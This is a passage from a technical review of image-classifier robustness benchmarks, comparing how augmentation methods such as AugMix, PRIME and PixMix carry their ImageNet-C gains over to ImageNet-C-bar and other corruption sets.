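| Adversarial noise in 3-by-3 blocks | 48.8 | 53.9 | 9.3 | 3.8 | 41% |
| DeepAugment | 46.6 | 51.0 | 11.5 | 6.7 | 58% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 17.1 | 9.4 | 55% |

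The clearest result is that AugMix and Patch Gaussian have almost identical errors on ImageNet-C, but AugMix's error is 4.2 points lower on ImageNet-C-bar. Mintun and colleagues averaged each result over five training runs, and the errors varied too little between runs for the gap to be due to chance.

Every method still improved on the ordinary network, and most of the stronger ones kept more than half of their gain. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* describes these results as showing that training on augmentations can overfit to specific corruption types, which is accurate but omits the remaining gains. The description fits Patch Gaussian well, but it fits AugMix and DeepAugment only in part.

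Mintun and colleagues instead compared methods by how much their error rises from ImageNet-C to ImageNet-C-bar. This makes strong methods look worse than they are. The rise is 7.3 points for both Patch Gaussian and DeepAugment with AugMix, but DeepAugment with AugMix had improved about twice as much on ImageNet-C and has the lowest error on both sets. They also concluded that broad schemes, which combine many types of alteration, generalise better, and they counted SIN among these. But SIN keeps a smaller share of its ImageNet-C improvement on ImageNet-C-bar than adversarial noise, a narrow method, does.

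The share becomes unreliable when the gain on ImageNet-C is small. If AutoAugment's error on ImageNet-C-bar were half a point higher, its share would fall from 65% to 48%.

Different training settings also complicate the comparison. Mintun and colleagues tested one network for each of three methods: adversarial noise, DeepAugment, and DeepAugment combined with AugMix. The methods' inventors had trained these networks with other settings, which may explain part of the gains.

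The shares were somewhat higher in an independent test. Modas and colleagues measured publicly released ResNet-50s on ImageNet-C and ImageNet-C-bar, and the accuracies imply that AugMix kept 71% of its gain on the new corruptions and DeepAugment kept 62%. With a smaller network and 100 classes, the shares were 54% and 48%, though the ordinary network's accuracy also differed between the two sets in that case.

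The error rates reported by Mintun and colleagues imply that, on CIFAR-10-C-bar, AutoAugment kept 80% of its gain from CIFAR-10-C, AugMix 70% and Patch Gaussian 33%. Patch Gaussian's remaining gain came entirely from one corruption type, blue noise sample, on which its error fell from 42.9% to 9.0%. On the other nine types together, it did slightly worse than no special training, mainly because its error on coloured fringes rose from 42.9% to 59.5%.

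### Whether the new set is simply harder

The two test sets are equally hard for an ordinary ResNet-50, but the new corruption types might be harder for every network that does well on ImageNet-C. Mintun and colleagues checked this with five networks whose robustness comes mainly from other sources, such as a better design or more training images. The gains in the table are relative to the ordinary ResNet-50.

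| Network | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on ImageNet-C-bar | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on ImageNet-C-bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt-101 trained on Instagram images | 38.1 | 39.2 | 20.0 | 18.5 |
| ResNeSt-50, a redesigned ResNet | 44.4 | 41.6 | 13.7 | 16.1 |
| Small vision transformer | 44.5 | 41.1 | 13.6 | 16.6 |
| Noisy Student, EfficientNet-B0 | 52.1 | 52.2 | 6.0 | 5.5 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 55.7 | 53.4 | 2.4 | 4.3 |

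(A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and compares them with one another in every layer, and EfficientNet-B0 is a compact convolutional network.)

These networks kept at least 90% of their gain, and three of them gained more on the new set than on the old one. The new corruption types are therefore not especially hard for robust networks in general, which makes it much more likely that augmentation caused the drop for augmentation methods.

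Noisy Student is a less convincing control than the others because it also trains on altered images. The fair comparison is with the plain EfficientNet-B0, which has the same design. Noisy Student improved on it by 3.6 points on ImageNet-C but only 1.2 on ImageNet-C-bar. This is only a hint, since it compares one network of each kind, but it is consistent with the augmentation results.

### Where the remaining gain comes from

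Results differ widely between the ten types, which the averages do not show. The table gives errors in per cent, starting with the type that was hardest for the ordinary network.

| Corruption type | Standard | Patch Gaussian | SIN | AugMix | DeepAugment | DeepAugment and AugMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concentric sine waves | 84.7 | 82.1 | 79.6 | 76.3 | 74.6 | 69.7 |
| Single-frequency noise | 79.0 | 76.7 | 69.2 | 67.4 | 50.9 | 48.0 |
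| Inverse sparkles | 76.7 | 76.5 | 77.3 | 76.4 | 74.7 | 74.3 |
| Plasma noise | 71.7 | 74.1 | 69.8 | 72.2 | 73.3 | 67.9 |
| Blue noise sample | 68.6 | 60.3 | 54.7 | 43.2 | 41.7 | 34.9 |
| Checkerboard | 49.4 | 48.5 | 52.8 | 46.1 | 53.9 | 49.8 |
| Caustic refraction | 42.8 | 42.1 | 44.1 | 39.2 | 40.9 | 39.8 |
| Brown noise | 37.5 | 38.9 | 37.8 | 38.8 | 37.2 | 35.2 |
| Perlin noise | 34.3 | 34.6 | 35.3 | 32.4 | 30.3 | 30.6 |
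| Sparkles | 32.4 | 32.1 | 37.0 | 32.3 | 32.9 | 32.9 |

Every method reduced the error on blue noise sample, with AugMix reducing it by 25 points. This corruption may not belong in a set of dissimilar corruptions, because it is conceptually similar to impulse noise, as Mintun and colleagues acknowledged. They suggested that their distance measure separates the two only because one adds dark pixels and the other bright ones.

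They recalculated the averages without two corruption types, blue noise sample and checkerboard. AutoAugment had done unusually well on checkerboard. On the remaining eight types, the ordinary network's average error is 57.4%, compared with 57.3% for AutoAugment, 57.2% for Patch Gaussian and 54.3% for AugMix. AutoAugment's advantage almost disappears, and AugMix's shrinks from 5.3 points to about 3.

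Removing types after seeing the results is a harsh test, because it leaves out the types on which some methods did best. But it shows how much the conclusion depends on a few choices. DeepAugment keeps most of its advantage after this removal, though almost all of that advantage comes from blue noise sample and the two wave patterns. On the other seven types together, DeepAugment is barely better than the ordinary network.

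Small gains on sparkles, Perlin noise and brown noise are weak evidence against the methods, because the ordinary network's error on these types is only 8 to 14 points above its usual clean error of about 24%, which leaves little room for improvement. The results on inverse sparkles and plasma noise are stronger evidence, because the ordinary network gets more than 70% of those images wrong and no method lowered the error by more than four points.

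### What similarity does not explain

SIN kept only a third of its gain, and MSD doesn't explain why. SIN repaints photographs in the style of random paintings, and the results don't look much like any corruption in either set. Mintun and colleagues wrote that MSD doesn't cover methods as complicated as SIN, and offered an explanation based on frequency instead. Repainting mainly changes texture, so it may help mostly with corruptions that damage fine detail, and ImageNet-C has more of these than ImageNet-C-bar. SIN's largest gains on ImageNet-C-bar were on blue noise sample and single-frequency noise, which fits this explanation fairly well. But Mintun and colleagues did not test it, for example by measuring how much of each corruption lies in the high frequencies.

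MSD also seems to work on corruptions other than those it was first tested on. When the test of 512 schemes was repeated on CIFAR-10-C-bar, MSD again correlated strongly with error for many corruption types, though weakly for some, including inverse sparkles. A scheme that happens to come close to one of the new corruptions therefore tends to do well on it.

*A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (2025) proposes a rival explanation, in which robustness depends on the distance between the altered image and the original photograph. In its experiments, every augmentation method that sometimes produced images close to the original improved overall robustness, while a style-based method that never did so brought no gain. This may help to explain why some methods work. It can't by itself explain why the same network does well on one set of corruptions and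 badly on another, because the distance from its training images to the originals is the same in both cases. The similarity of the training images to the test corruptions offers an explanation for that difference.

### Augmentations as a training set, corruption types as a test set

In Mintun and colleagues' analogy, the augmentations are the training examples and the corruption types are the test examples. ImageNet-C-bar therefore has only ten test examples, too few to measure an average gain precisely. AugMix's results on the individual types range from a gain of 25.4 points on blue noise sample to a loss of 1.3 on brown noise, with an average gain of 5.3. If the types were a random sample of all possible corruptions, that average would have a standard error of about 2.6, so another ten types could easily give an average of 3 or 8. They are not a random sample, so the real uncertainty is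 harder to estimate. The evidence for ranking AugMix above Patch Gaussian is stronger, because AugMix was better on nine of the ten types.

Mintun and colleagues also pointed out that the benchmark's four tuning types resemble the fifteen test types too closely to serve as a separate set for choosing between methods. They proposed instead applying two dissimilar sets of corruption types to the ImageNet validation images, with one set used to develop a method and the other kept for the final test.

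ImageNet-C-bar can play the second role only as long as researchers don't fit their methods to it. *Fourier-basis Functions to Bridge Augmentation Gap* (2024) shows how easily training augmentations can overlap with the benchmark's corruptions. It describes a method that adds wave patterns to the training images, and some of its clearest improvements are on single-frequency noise and concentric sine waves, which are also wave patterns. Mintun and colleagues released the code for their selection procedure and suggested using it to generate a new set of dissimilar corruptions when checking a supposedly robust system.

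## Whether the fifteen corruptions stand for others

Hendrycks and Dietterich thought their fifteen corruption types were diverse enough to indicate how a classifier will do on other corruptions. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici later found a way to measure this diversity, and their results suggest that about half of the types test much the same ability.

### The overlapping score

Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*, say that two corruptions overlap if robustness to one goes with robustness to the other. As in their 2019 study, they measure the robustness of a network *m* to a corruption *c* by the share of its clean accuracy that it keeps:

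$$R_c^{m}=\frac{A_c}{A_{\text{clean}}}.$$

To compare corruptions *c*₁ and *c*₂, they train three copies of the same network. The standard copy sees only clean images. In the training batches of the other two, *m*₁ and *m*₂, half of the images have *c*₁ or *c*₂ respectively. The overlapping score is

$$O_{c_1,c_2}=\max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{R_{c_2}^{m_1}-R_{c_2}^{\text{std}}}{R_{c_2}^{m_2}-R_{c_2}^{\text{std}}}+\frac{R_{c_1}^{m_2}-R_{c_1}^{\text{std}}}{R_{c_1}^{m_1}-R_{c_1}^{\text{std}}}\right)\right\}.$$

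The first fraction is the gain on *c*₂ from training on *c*₁, divided by the gain from training on *c*₂ itself. The second is the same with the corruptions swapped. The score is 1 if the corruptions are identical and 0 if training on either gives no gain on the other.

The distortion studies from before 2019 are examples, although they fine-tuned trained networks instead of training from scratch. In the blur experiments of Vasiljevic and colleagues, training on strong defocus gave 52% of the possible gain on camera shake, and training on camera shake gave 81% of the possible gain on strong defocus. The average of these shares gives an overlap of about 0.67. For noise and blur, Dodge and Karam's published accuracy areas give shares of 5% and −12%. Their average is negative, so the overlap is 0.

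The score averages over the two directions, so it doesn't show that camera shake was the more useful training corruption. It also treats harm the same as no effect.

### An unbalanced benchmark

Laugros and colleagues calculated the score for every pair of ImageNet-C's corruption types, using 100 ImageNet classes. A ResNet-18 and a DenseNet-121 gave very similar results. The three noise types overlapped strongly with one another. More surprisingly, noise, blur, pixelation and JPEG compression, which all damage fine texture, also overlapped significantly. This fits the frequency explanation of Yin and colleagues.

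When corruptions overlap, a method that helps against one tends to lower the error on many others, and the mCE counts each improvement separately. Laugros and colleagues therefore call ImageNet-C unbalanced. They divided its corruptions into the eight that overlap most (three noises, four blurs and pixelation) and the other seven, and compared four robust ResNet-50s with an ordinary one. The table shows corruption errors in per cent, and its last two columns are for new corruptions, explained below.

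| Training method | Eight overlapping types | Other seven types | Border | Obstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 81 | 73 | 53 | 63 |
| SIN and photographs | 71 | 68 | 56 | 69 |
| AugMix | 66 | 65 | 50 | 63 |
| Adversarial noise in 3-by-3 blocks | 60 | 68 | 58 | 71 |
| DeepAugment | 59 | 63 | 60 | 72 |

Each method gained about two to four times as much on the eight overlapping types as on the other seven. The eight types left more room for improvement, but this explains only part of the difference. By Hendrycks and Dietterich's published figures, an ordinary ResNet-50's error is about 43 points above its clean error on the eight types and 30 points above it on the other seven.

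Laugros and colleagues attribute the pattern directly to the imbalance, since the inventors of three of these methods had used ImageNet-C as their benchmark. That is plausible, but the table can't show why anyone chose a method. Adversarial noise training, for example, would have helped most against noise whatever the benchmark contained.

They also looked for corruptions that ImageNet-C doesn't cover. They tried several candidates, including shearing and artificial rain, and found two that had no overlap with any of the fifteen types. "Border" paints a frame 10 to 45 pixels wide around the image in one random shade, and "obstruction" hides a random square with sides of 50 to 120 pixels. Three of the four robust networks did worse than the ordinary network on both. The fourth, AugMix, did slightly better on border and no better on obstruction.

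On ImageNet-C-bar's checkerboard corruption, which also hides parts of the picture, AugMix again did better than the ordinary network and the other three methods did worse. AugMix may have an advantage because it rotates and shifts training photographs, which leaves empty strips at their edges. The other three methods scored better than the ordinary network on ImageNet-C but did worse on partly hidden objects, which are common in real photographs.

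### Choosing corruptions that predict other shifts

If overlap makes a benchmark less informative, a selection with less overlap should predict more. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021) tested this with forty candidate corruptions in *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*. They calculated all the overlapping scores and used a clustering program to group corruptions with similar scores into six categories. Five were easy to interpret (spatial transformations, blurs, changes of lighting, fine-grained artifacts and colour distortions), and the sixth was a mixture.

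A test of the categories measured how much accuracy 21 existing networks lost on each corruption. The losses on two corruptions from the same category had an average correlation of 0.67, compared with 0.10 for corruptions from different categories.

They then assembled thousands of small benchmarks by drawing corruptions at random from a set number of categories. For each benchmark, they compared the networks' average loss of accuracy with their loss on five collections of unedited images:

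- **ImageNetV2** is the new test set that Recht and colleagues collected.
- **ObjectNet** shows objects at odd angles and against varied backgrounds.
- **ImageNet-A** contains photographs that ResNet-50 networks get wrong.
- **ImageNet-R** and **ImageNet-Sketch** contain artistic renditions and drawings.

The table gives the correlation, averaged over the five collections.

| Benchmark | Corruption types | Mean correlation |
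|---|---|---|
| 2 categories, 3 types from each | 6 | 0.668 |
| 3 categories, 2 types from each | 6 | 0.694 |
| 6 categories, 1 type from each | 6 | 0.716 |
| 4 categories, 3 types from each | 12 | 0.720 |
| 6 categories, 2 types from each | 12 | 0.740 |
| 6 categories, 3 types from each | 18 | 0.748 |
| ImageNet-C | 15 | 0.702 |

Six corruptions from six different categories predicted the networks' losses slightly better than all fifteen in ImageNet-C. Benchmarks also predicted losses better when every category had the same number of corruptions. Laugros and colleagues started with benchmarks that had two corruptions from each category, then swapped some to make the categories unequal. The correlation fell from 0.740 to 0.680 for the most unequal benchmarks.

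These differences are modest and depend on the collection. ImageNet-C was the better predictor for ImageNetV2, with a correlation of 0.857 against 0.785 for the 18-type benchmarks. On the other four collections, its correlation averaged 0.66, against 0.74 for the 18-type benchmarks. The sample is also small. With 21 networks, a single correlation of 0.70 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.38 to 0.87, although comparing benchmarks on the same networks removes some of that uncertainty.

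Laugros and colleagues call the five collections "natural corruptions", but a drawing or an unusual camera angle is a different kind of shift. Their results therefore show which corruptions best predict robustness to other shifts, but not which ones best predict robustness to real fog or sensor noise.

### Four extra types, or nineteen in all

Mintun and colleagues objected that the four tuning types (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturate) resemble the fifteen too closely. This objection also applies to using the four as a held-out test, but it is weakest for saturate, because none of the fifteen mainly changes an image's colours.

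Some researchers still hold the four extra types out. In *BIRD*, Pogoncheff and Beyeler (2025) trained "teacher" networks on the fifteen types. They then trained "student" networks on clean images only, with a penalty when the similarities between a student's representations of different images didn't match its teacher's. They tested the students on clean images and on the four extra types. When the teachers had learned from CIFAR-10 and the students from CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the method raised the students' accuracy by an average of 4.5 points, about a third of the gap to students trained directly on corrupted images.

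The four types (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturate) were absent from training, but they may have influenced the choice of settings. Pogoncheff and Beyeler chose which layers to match partly by how well their features withstood ImageNet-C corruptions, and they don't say that they left the four out of this step. For methods with adjustable settings, they also tried several values and reported the best result. The results on spatter and saturate are better evidence of general robustness than the average over all four, because the teachers had already been exposed to shot noise and defocus blur, which closely resemble speckle noise and Gaussian blur.

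*Later Is Better* (2026) uses the four extra types as a second test. It studies vision transformers that save computation by processing fewer image patches, and compares cutting patches mostly in later layers with cutting them evenly throughout. At severity 5, cutting later was better by an average of 1.17 points on the fifteen types and 1.66 on the extra four, where gains ranged from 0.71 on Gaussian blur to 2.57 on spatter. This is good evidence that the result doesn't depend on which of the benchmark's types someone tests, but weak evidence about corruptions unlike all nineteen.

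Other papers count all nineteen types as ImageNet-C. The effect on their conclusions depends on what they measure:

- Siedel, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Combined Image Data Augmentations diminish the benefits of Adaptive Label Smoothing*, define robustness as average accuracy over "19 real-world corruptions". Some of their networks trained on Gaussian noise, and many trained on random changes of brightness, contrast and colour, so the average includes corruptions close to the training images. Their main comparison is less affected, because it is between networks with the same augmentations and different training labels.
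- Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 networks on 100,000 images per severity, drawn at random from all nineteen types. They did not use the corruptions to train or tune the networks, so they had no need of a separate tuning set.
- *SwordBench* also gives the number as nineteen, but it uses the corruptions to make pairs of clean and damaged images for its steering tests and doesn't compute a robustness score.

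The count of fifteen has not disappeared. *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (2025), for example, uses only the original types.

None of the three papers that count nineteen types appears to have tuned a method on the four extra types and then reported results on them as a test. Later work could do so, because a researcher who wants a score comparable with a nineteen-type average has no types left in the benchmark for choosing settings. A nineteen-type average also doesn't fix the imbalance, since Hendrycks and Dietterich made one extra type for each group. Noise and blur make up 7 of the 15 types and 9 of the 19, about 47% in both cases.

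Choosing one type from each of the original groups doesn't remove the overlap either. *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (2026) tests classifiers that first identify features a person would understand and then use them to choose a label. It takes motion blur, Gaussian noise, JPEG compression and fog from the released files, and the first three are all among the overlapping types that damage texture. It adds six sensor and transmission faults that it describes as missing from the benchmark, but one of them, salt-and-pepper noise, is very similar to ImageNet-C's impulse noise.

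### Real photographs

All of these corruptions come from computer programs, and researchers disagree about how much they reveal about unedited photographs. Taori, Dave and colleagues tested 204 networks under 213 conditions, 38 of them corruptions, in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. Like relative mCE, their measure separates robustness from general accuracy. They fitted a curve β to networks with ordinary training, which predicts accuracy on a shifted test set from accuracy on the standard one. A network's effective robustness is its distance above the curve:

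$$\rho(f)=\text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f)-\beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{standard}}(f)\big).$$

Taori and colleagues found that robustness to synthetic changes was "at most weakly predictive" of robustness to natural shifts. They also found that most training methods designed for robustness did not raise accuracy under natural shifts above what a model's standard test accuracy would predict. Among networks more accurate than a ResNet-50, the main exceptions were trained on far more data, and even those typically exceeded the predicted accuracy by only one or two percentage points.

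This seems to conflict with the correlation of 0.70 that Laugros and colleagues found for ImageNet-C. But some of their 21 networks were trained on very large image collections, and such networks tend to do well on both corruptions and natural shifts. Including them can produce a high correlation even if training against corruptions doesn't improve performance on natural shifts.

The natural test sets that Taori and colleagues used also contain few corruptions, so a method that fails on them could still work on photographs taken in real fog. The sets consist of newly collected photographs, pictures of objects in unusual positions, images chosen because they are hard to classify, and video frames, some of which may be blurred by motion.

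Hendrycks and colleagues tested real blur in *The Many Faces of Robustness*. They searched Flickr for the names of ImageNet objects together with the word "blurry" and collected 1,000 photographs from 100 classes. They found that performance on ImageNet-C's artificial blurs tracked performance on these photographs, and that training on altered images improved accuracy on the photographs. They took this as evidence against a general divide between synthetic and natural robustness.

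The evidence covers only blur, which is probably among the easier corruptions to imitate. The test set also has only 1,000 photographs, so an error rate near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 points, which is too large to separate methods with similar error rates. Results were less encouraging in the same paper's test on storefronts photographed with an older camera system, where all the augmentation methods in the comparison performed about equally well.

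Mintun and colleagues suggested that visual similarity could explain the disagreement. Robustness to an artificial corruption would carry over only to real images that look similar, and the two groups had used different real images. This fits the results, since artificial blur looks like real blur, but no corruption in ImageNet-C makes a chair look as if it is lying on its side.

None of these studies tests the idea. The distance measure behind ImageNet-C-bar can't be applied directly to a blurry photograph from Flickr, because it compares each altered image with its clean original and the photograph doesn't have one. To measure the distance, someone would have to photograph the same scenes twice, in focus and out of focus.

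## Training methods since 2021, tested on both sets of corruptions

ImageNet-C-bar lets researchers test a training method on corruption types unlike the original fifteen. Mintun and colleagues found that AugMix kept 60% of its ImageNet-C gain on the new set, while Patch Gaussian kept only 13%. Four newer methods have results on both sets, and the share they kept ranges from 28% to 160%. These methods are PRIME, PixMix, training with added waves, and Suppress and Diversify. The ones with the highest shares train on patterns that look like some of the new corruptions, so a high share is no longer good evidence of general robustness.

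### PRIME: random filters, warps and colour changes

Modas and colleagues replaced AugMix's nine named operations with three broad families of random changes. Within each family, they fixed the typical strength and smoothness of the changes and left everything else as random as possible.

- **Filters** add to each pixel a random weighted sum of the 3-by-3 block around it.
- **Warps** shift each point of the image by a smoothly varying random amount, which is zero at the border.
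- **Colour changes** add a random mixture of sine waves to each colour value *x* between 0 and 1:

$$x'=x+\sum_{n}\beta_n\sin(\pi n x),$$

where the program draws each β*ₙ* from a bell curve. Every sine is zero at *x* = 0 and *x* = 1, so those two extremes stay fixed. With a single wave, *n* = 1 and β₁ = 0.1, a mid-grey of 0.5 becomes 0.6. For full-size images *n* can go up to 500, and a wave that fine can push two nearly equal shades in opposite directions, which makes a smooth patch of sky look grainy.

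The program makes three altered copies of a photograph, each with up to three of these changes, and blends them with the original in random proportions, much as AugMix does.

Modas and colleagues did not add noise to their training images because most corruption benchmarks forbid it. But they point out that blending colour changes produces images that look noisy anyway. In a smaller test with 100 classes, the colour changes alone raised accuracy on the noise types from 27.3% to 67.4%. AugMix similarly produces images that look motion-blurred, without applying motion blur itself.

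The table gives errors for ResNet-50 in per cent, calculated from the published accuracies.

| Training method | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on ImageNet-C-bar | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on ImageNet-C-bar | Share carried over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 60.8 | 60.0 | – | – | – |
| AugMix | 51.7 | 53.5 | 9.1 | 6.5 | 71% |
| DeepAugment | 47.4 | 51.7 | 13.4 | 8.3 | 62% |
| PRIME | 45.0 | 50.4 | 15.8 | 9.6 | 61% |

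PRIME has the lowest error on both sets, but the share of its ImageNet-C gain that transfers to ImageNet-C-bar is no larger than for the older methods. Its lead over AugMix shrinks from 6.7 points on ImageNet-C to 3.1 on ImageNet-C-bar.

The results by corruption type are more encouraging. PRIME lowered the error by 12 points on plasma noise and 7 on inverse sparkles, where earlier methods had made almost no progress. Modas and colleagues set the strength of each change by looking at the altered images rather than comparing benchmark scores, so they are less likely to have fitted PRIME to either set of corruptions.

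### PixMix: blending photographs with fractals

In *PixMix*, Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues (2021) argued that noise makes training images more random but adds no structure, so they wanted to add edges, curves and repeated shapes instead. They collected 14,230 fractals, intricate patterns that repeat at many scales, from an art website. They also used 4,700 feature visualisations, which are images computed to make one unit of a trained network respond as strongly as possible. PixMix mixes these pictures into the training photographs.

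1. Half the time, it applies one ordinary operation, such as rotating or posterising.
2. It picks a number of mixing rounds from zero to four.
3. In each round, it takes either a newly altered copy of the photograph or one of the collected pictures.
4. It adds this to the current image with random weights, or raises both to random powers and multiplies them.

The network then has to give the photograph's original label.

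The PixMix paper reports mCE on ImageNet-C but plain error on ImageNet-C-bar. With mCE converted to plain error, PixMix lowered ResNet-50's error from 61.9% to 51.5% on ImageNet-C and from 61.0% to 44.3% on ImageNet-C-bar. The gain was 10.4 points on ImageNet-C and 16.7 points on ImageNet-C-bar, or about 1.6 times as large. AugMix, trained without its consistency loss in this comparison, gained about three quarters as much on ImageNet-C-bar as on ImageNet-C.

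The errors on the individual types of ImageNet-C-bar, in per cent, show where this unusual result comes from.

| Corruption type | Standard | AugMix | PixMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentric sine waves | 86 | 83 | 48 |
| Single-frequency noise | 80 | 76 | 47 |
| Plasma noise | 77 | 71 | 48 |
| Blue noise sample | 62 | 51 | 40 |
| Inverse sparkles | 78 | 75 | 65 |
| Brown noise | 45 | 42 | 34 |
| Checkerboard | 55 | 48 | 48 |
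| Sparkles | 38 | 36 | 33 |
| Perlin noise | 41 | 38 | 37 |
| Caustic refraction | 48 | 45 | 44 |

The first three types account for 60% of the gain, plausibly because they resemble the fractals and feature visualisations. The feature visualisations come from the early layers of networks, where filters tend to respond to stripes and simple textures, and many fractals contain rings and cloudy swirls. Hendrycks and colleagues did not measure this similarity. Feature visualisations can't explain the whole gain, because fractals alone lowered the error on ImageNet-C-bar to 47.4%.

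On the seven types other than those three, PixMix still gained 9.4 points on average, close to its gain on ImageNet-C, while AugMix gained 4.6. CIFAR-10-C-bar provides another check because it includes neither the wave patterns nor plasma noise. PixMix lowered the error from 26.4% to 13.6% there, and from 26.4% to 9.5% on CIFAR-10-C. The first reduction is 76% of the second, only slightly better than AugMix's 71%. The 160% therefore depends heavily on which ten types are in ImageNet-C-bar, but most of PixMix's advantage over AugMix seems to be real.

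### Adding waves, and a third test set

*Fourier-basis Functions to Bridge Augmentation Gap* starts from the observation that ordinary augmentations change many frequencies at once and may leave gaps. Its method adds a single striped wave to each colour channel *c* of a photograph:

$$x'_c=\mathrm{clip}\big(x_c+\sigma_c\,A_{f_c,\omega_c}\big).$$

*A* is a wave with frequency *f* and direction ω, both drawn at random, and σ is its strength, which is usually small but occasionally large. Red, green and blue get different waves, so a grid of coloured stripes appears over the photograph.

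Images with waves look so unnatural that they distort the averages on which batch normalisation relies. The network therefore has two sets of normalisation layers, one for images with waves and one for all others, and uses only the second set in testing. The training loss is the average of the losses on the two kinds of image. With separate layers, the waves raised a ResNet-18's accuracy on ImageNet-C from 32.9% to 35.9%, but with shared layers they raised it to only 33.3%.

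The paper also tests on a third set, ImageNet-3DCC, whose corruptions depend on the depth of the scene. The table gives errors in per cent for ResNet-50s, including a PRIME network that the researchers trained from scratch in their own setup.

| Training method | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C-bar | ImageNet-3DCC | Share carried over to ImageNet-C-bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 60.8 | 60.1 | 58.8 | – |
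| AugMix | 56.6 | 55.4 | 58.1 | 112% |
| PRIME | 50.8 | 53.6 | 52.8 | 65% |
| Waves | 53.8 | 52.4 | 53.8 | 110% |
| PRIME and waves | 46.1 | 45.8 | 49.8 | 97% |

Training with waves has a share of 110%, but two of the ten types in ImageNet-C-bar are wave patterns. In Modas and colleagues' results, an ordinary ResNet-50 correctly classified only 19% of the images with single-frequency noise and 14% of those with concentric sine waves. Raising its accuracy on both types to the level for clean photographs would by itself lower the average error by about 12 points. Training with waves lowered the average error by 7.7 points, so these two types could account for the whole gain. The paper plots improvements on other types too, such as plasma noise, but gives no average that excludes the two wave types.

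Waves beat PRIME by 1.2 points on ImageNet-C-bar, but PRIME was better by 3.0 points on ImageNet-C and by 1.0 on a third set, ImageNet-3DCC. The overlap between waves and ImageNet-C-bar probably explains why waves did better only on that set. Waves are still useful, because adding them to PRIME lowered the error on ImageNet-3DCC by another 3 points.

Comparing shares across papers is risky. AugMix's share is 112% here, while other groups measured between 60% and 76% for it on ResNet-50. AugMix gained only 4 to 5 points in this setup, so a small change in either error changes the share a lot.

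### Suppress and Diversify: replacing the fragile filters

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Suppress and Diversify*, changed the filters at the start of the network instead of the training images, because they had found that features become less stable under corruption from layer to layer.

During an early phase of training, between epochs, a program runs a batch of clean images *x* and altered copies *x̂* through the first layer. It then gives the layer's *K* filters a joint score:

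$$S=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}R\big(P_k(x),P_k(\hat{x})\big)+\lambda\,\sigma(n/N).$$

*P*ₖ is the output of filter *k*, and *R* measures how similar its outputs are on the clean and altered images. The last term grows from the first check to the last (*n* = *N*, with *N* = 5), which favours later and better-trained versions of the filters. The program saves the version with the highest score. It then keeps the more stable half of those filters and replaces the rest with copies of that half, made by shuffling their channels and flipping or transposing them. Transposing can turn a vertical edge detector into a horizontal one. In the main experiments, these filters stay fixed while the rest of the network trains normally.

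For an ordinary ResNet-50, the mCE fell from 76.7% to 72.4% on ImageNet-C and from 79.4% to 78.2% on ImageNet-C-bar, where it is calculated relative to AlexNet's errors on the new corruption types. The drop on ImageNet-C-bar was 28% of the drop on ImageNet-C. The model's clean accuracy fell from 75.7% to 74.5%. The 28% share is based on mCE, while the shares for PRIME and the waves are based on plain error, but using mCE for those changes them by only a few percentage points.

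Yang and colleagues tested 28 combinations of network and training recipe on the full set of ImageNet classes and on ImageNetV2-C, which applies the original fifteen corruption types to the new photographs that Recht and colleagues collected. The averages below are calculated from their results.

| Test set | Photographs | Corruption types | Average fall in mCE (points) | Combinations that improved |
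|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C | Original | Original | 3.3 | 28 of 28 |
| ImageNetV2-C | New | Original | 2.7 | 28 of 28 |
| ImageNet-3DCC | Original | New | 1.3 | 26 of 28 |
| ImageNet-C-bar | Original | New | 0.7 | 16 of 28 |

Most of the gain remains on new photographs, but only a fifth of it remains on the new corruption types in ImageNet-C-bar. With AugMix, the method lowered the mCE by 4.7 points on ImageNet-C and raised it by 0.6 on ImageNet-C-bar. A difference as small as 0.6 points could be chance for a single network, since the accuracy of eight ResNet-18s trained with different random seeds ranged from 34.2% to 37.6% on ImageNet-C. The pattern over 28 combinations is much less likely to be due to chance.

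The way Yang and colleagues developed the method may explain this. They made the altered copies *x̂* by changing the contrast and adding noise, which both resemble ImageNet-C corruptions. They chose this pair from seven options after comparing them on ImageNet-C and ImageNetV2-C, and they also compared other settings on these datasets. With a modern training recipe, about four fifths of a ResNet-50's improvement in mCE came from the three noise types and pixelation, and the model became worse on snow, fog and brightness.

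Yang and colleagues write that gains across noise, blur, weather and digital corruptions confirm that the method is "not overfitting to specific corruptions". But all of those corruptions come from the original fifteen, so the gains show at most that the method doesn't depend on one or two of them. The paper's results on ImageNet-C-bar are the better test, and they suggest that the method does overfit to the original fifteen.

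### Papers that report only the original types

Yang and colleagues compared their method with nine others on ImageNet-C only. Without stronger augmentation, their method reached 42.7% accuracy, and the next best reached 41.4%. Because so little of their method's gain carries over to unfamiliar corruptions, the 1.3-point lead is almost no evidence of which method would do better on them.

*MoireDB* (Matsuo, Hayamizu and colleagues, 2025) likewise tested only on CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C. It kept PixMix's mixing procedure but replaced the pictures with moiré patterns, which a program generates by overlaying up to three sets of concentric rings. This avoids the copyright problems of downloaded art. The error on CIFAR-10-C was 9.4% with moiré patterns, 10.8% with fractals and 9.5% with feature visualisations.

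ImageNet-C-bar would now be a poor test of that result. The brightness of each set of rings in the training images follows a cosine wave outward from its centre, which is very close to the concentric sine waves in ImageNet-C-bar. CIFAR-10-C-bar has no such corruption and would be a fairer test.

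## Adapting to corrupted images at test time, 2020 to 2026

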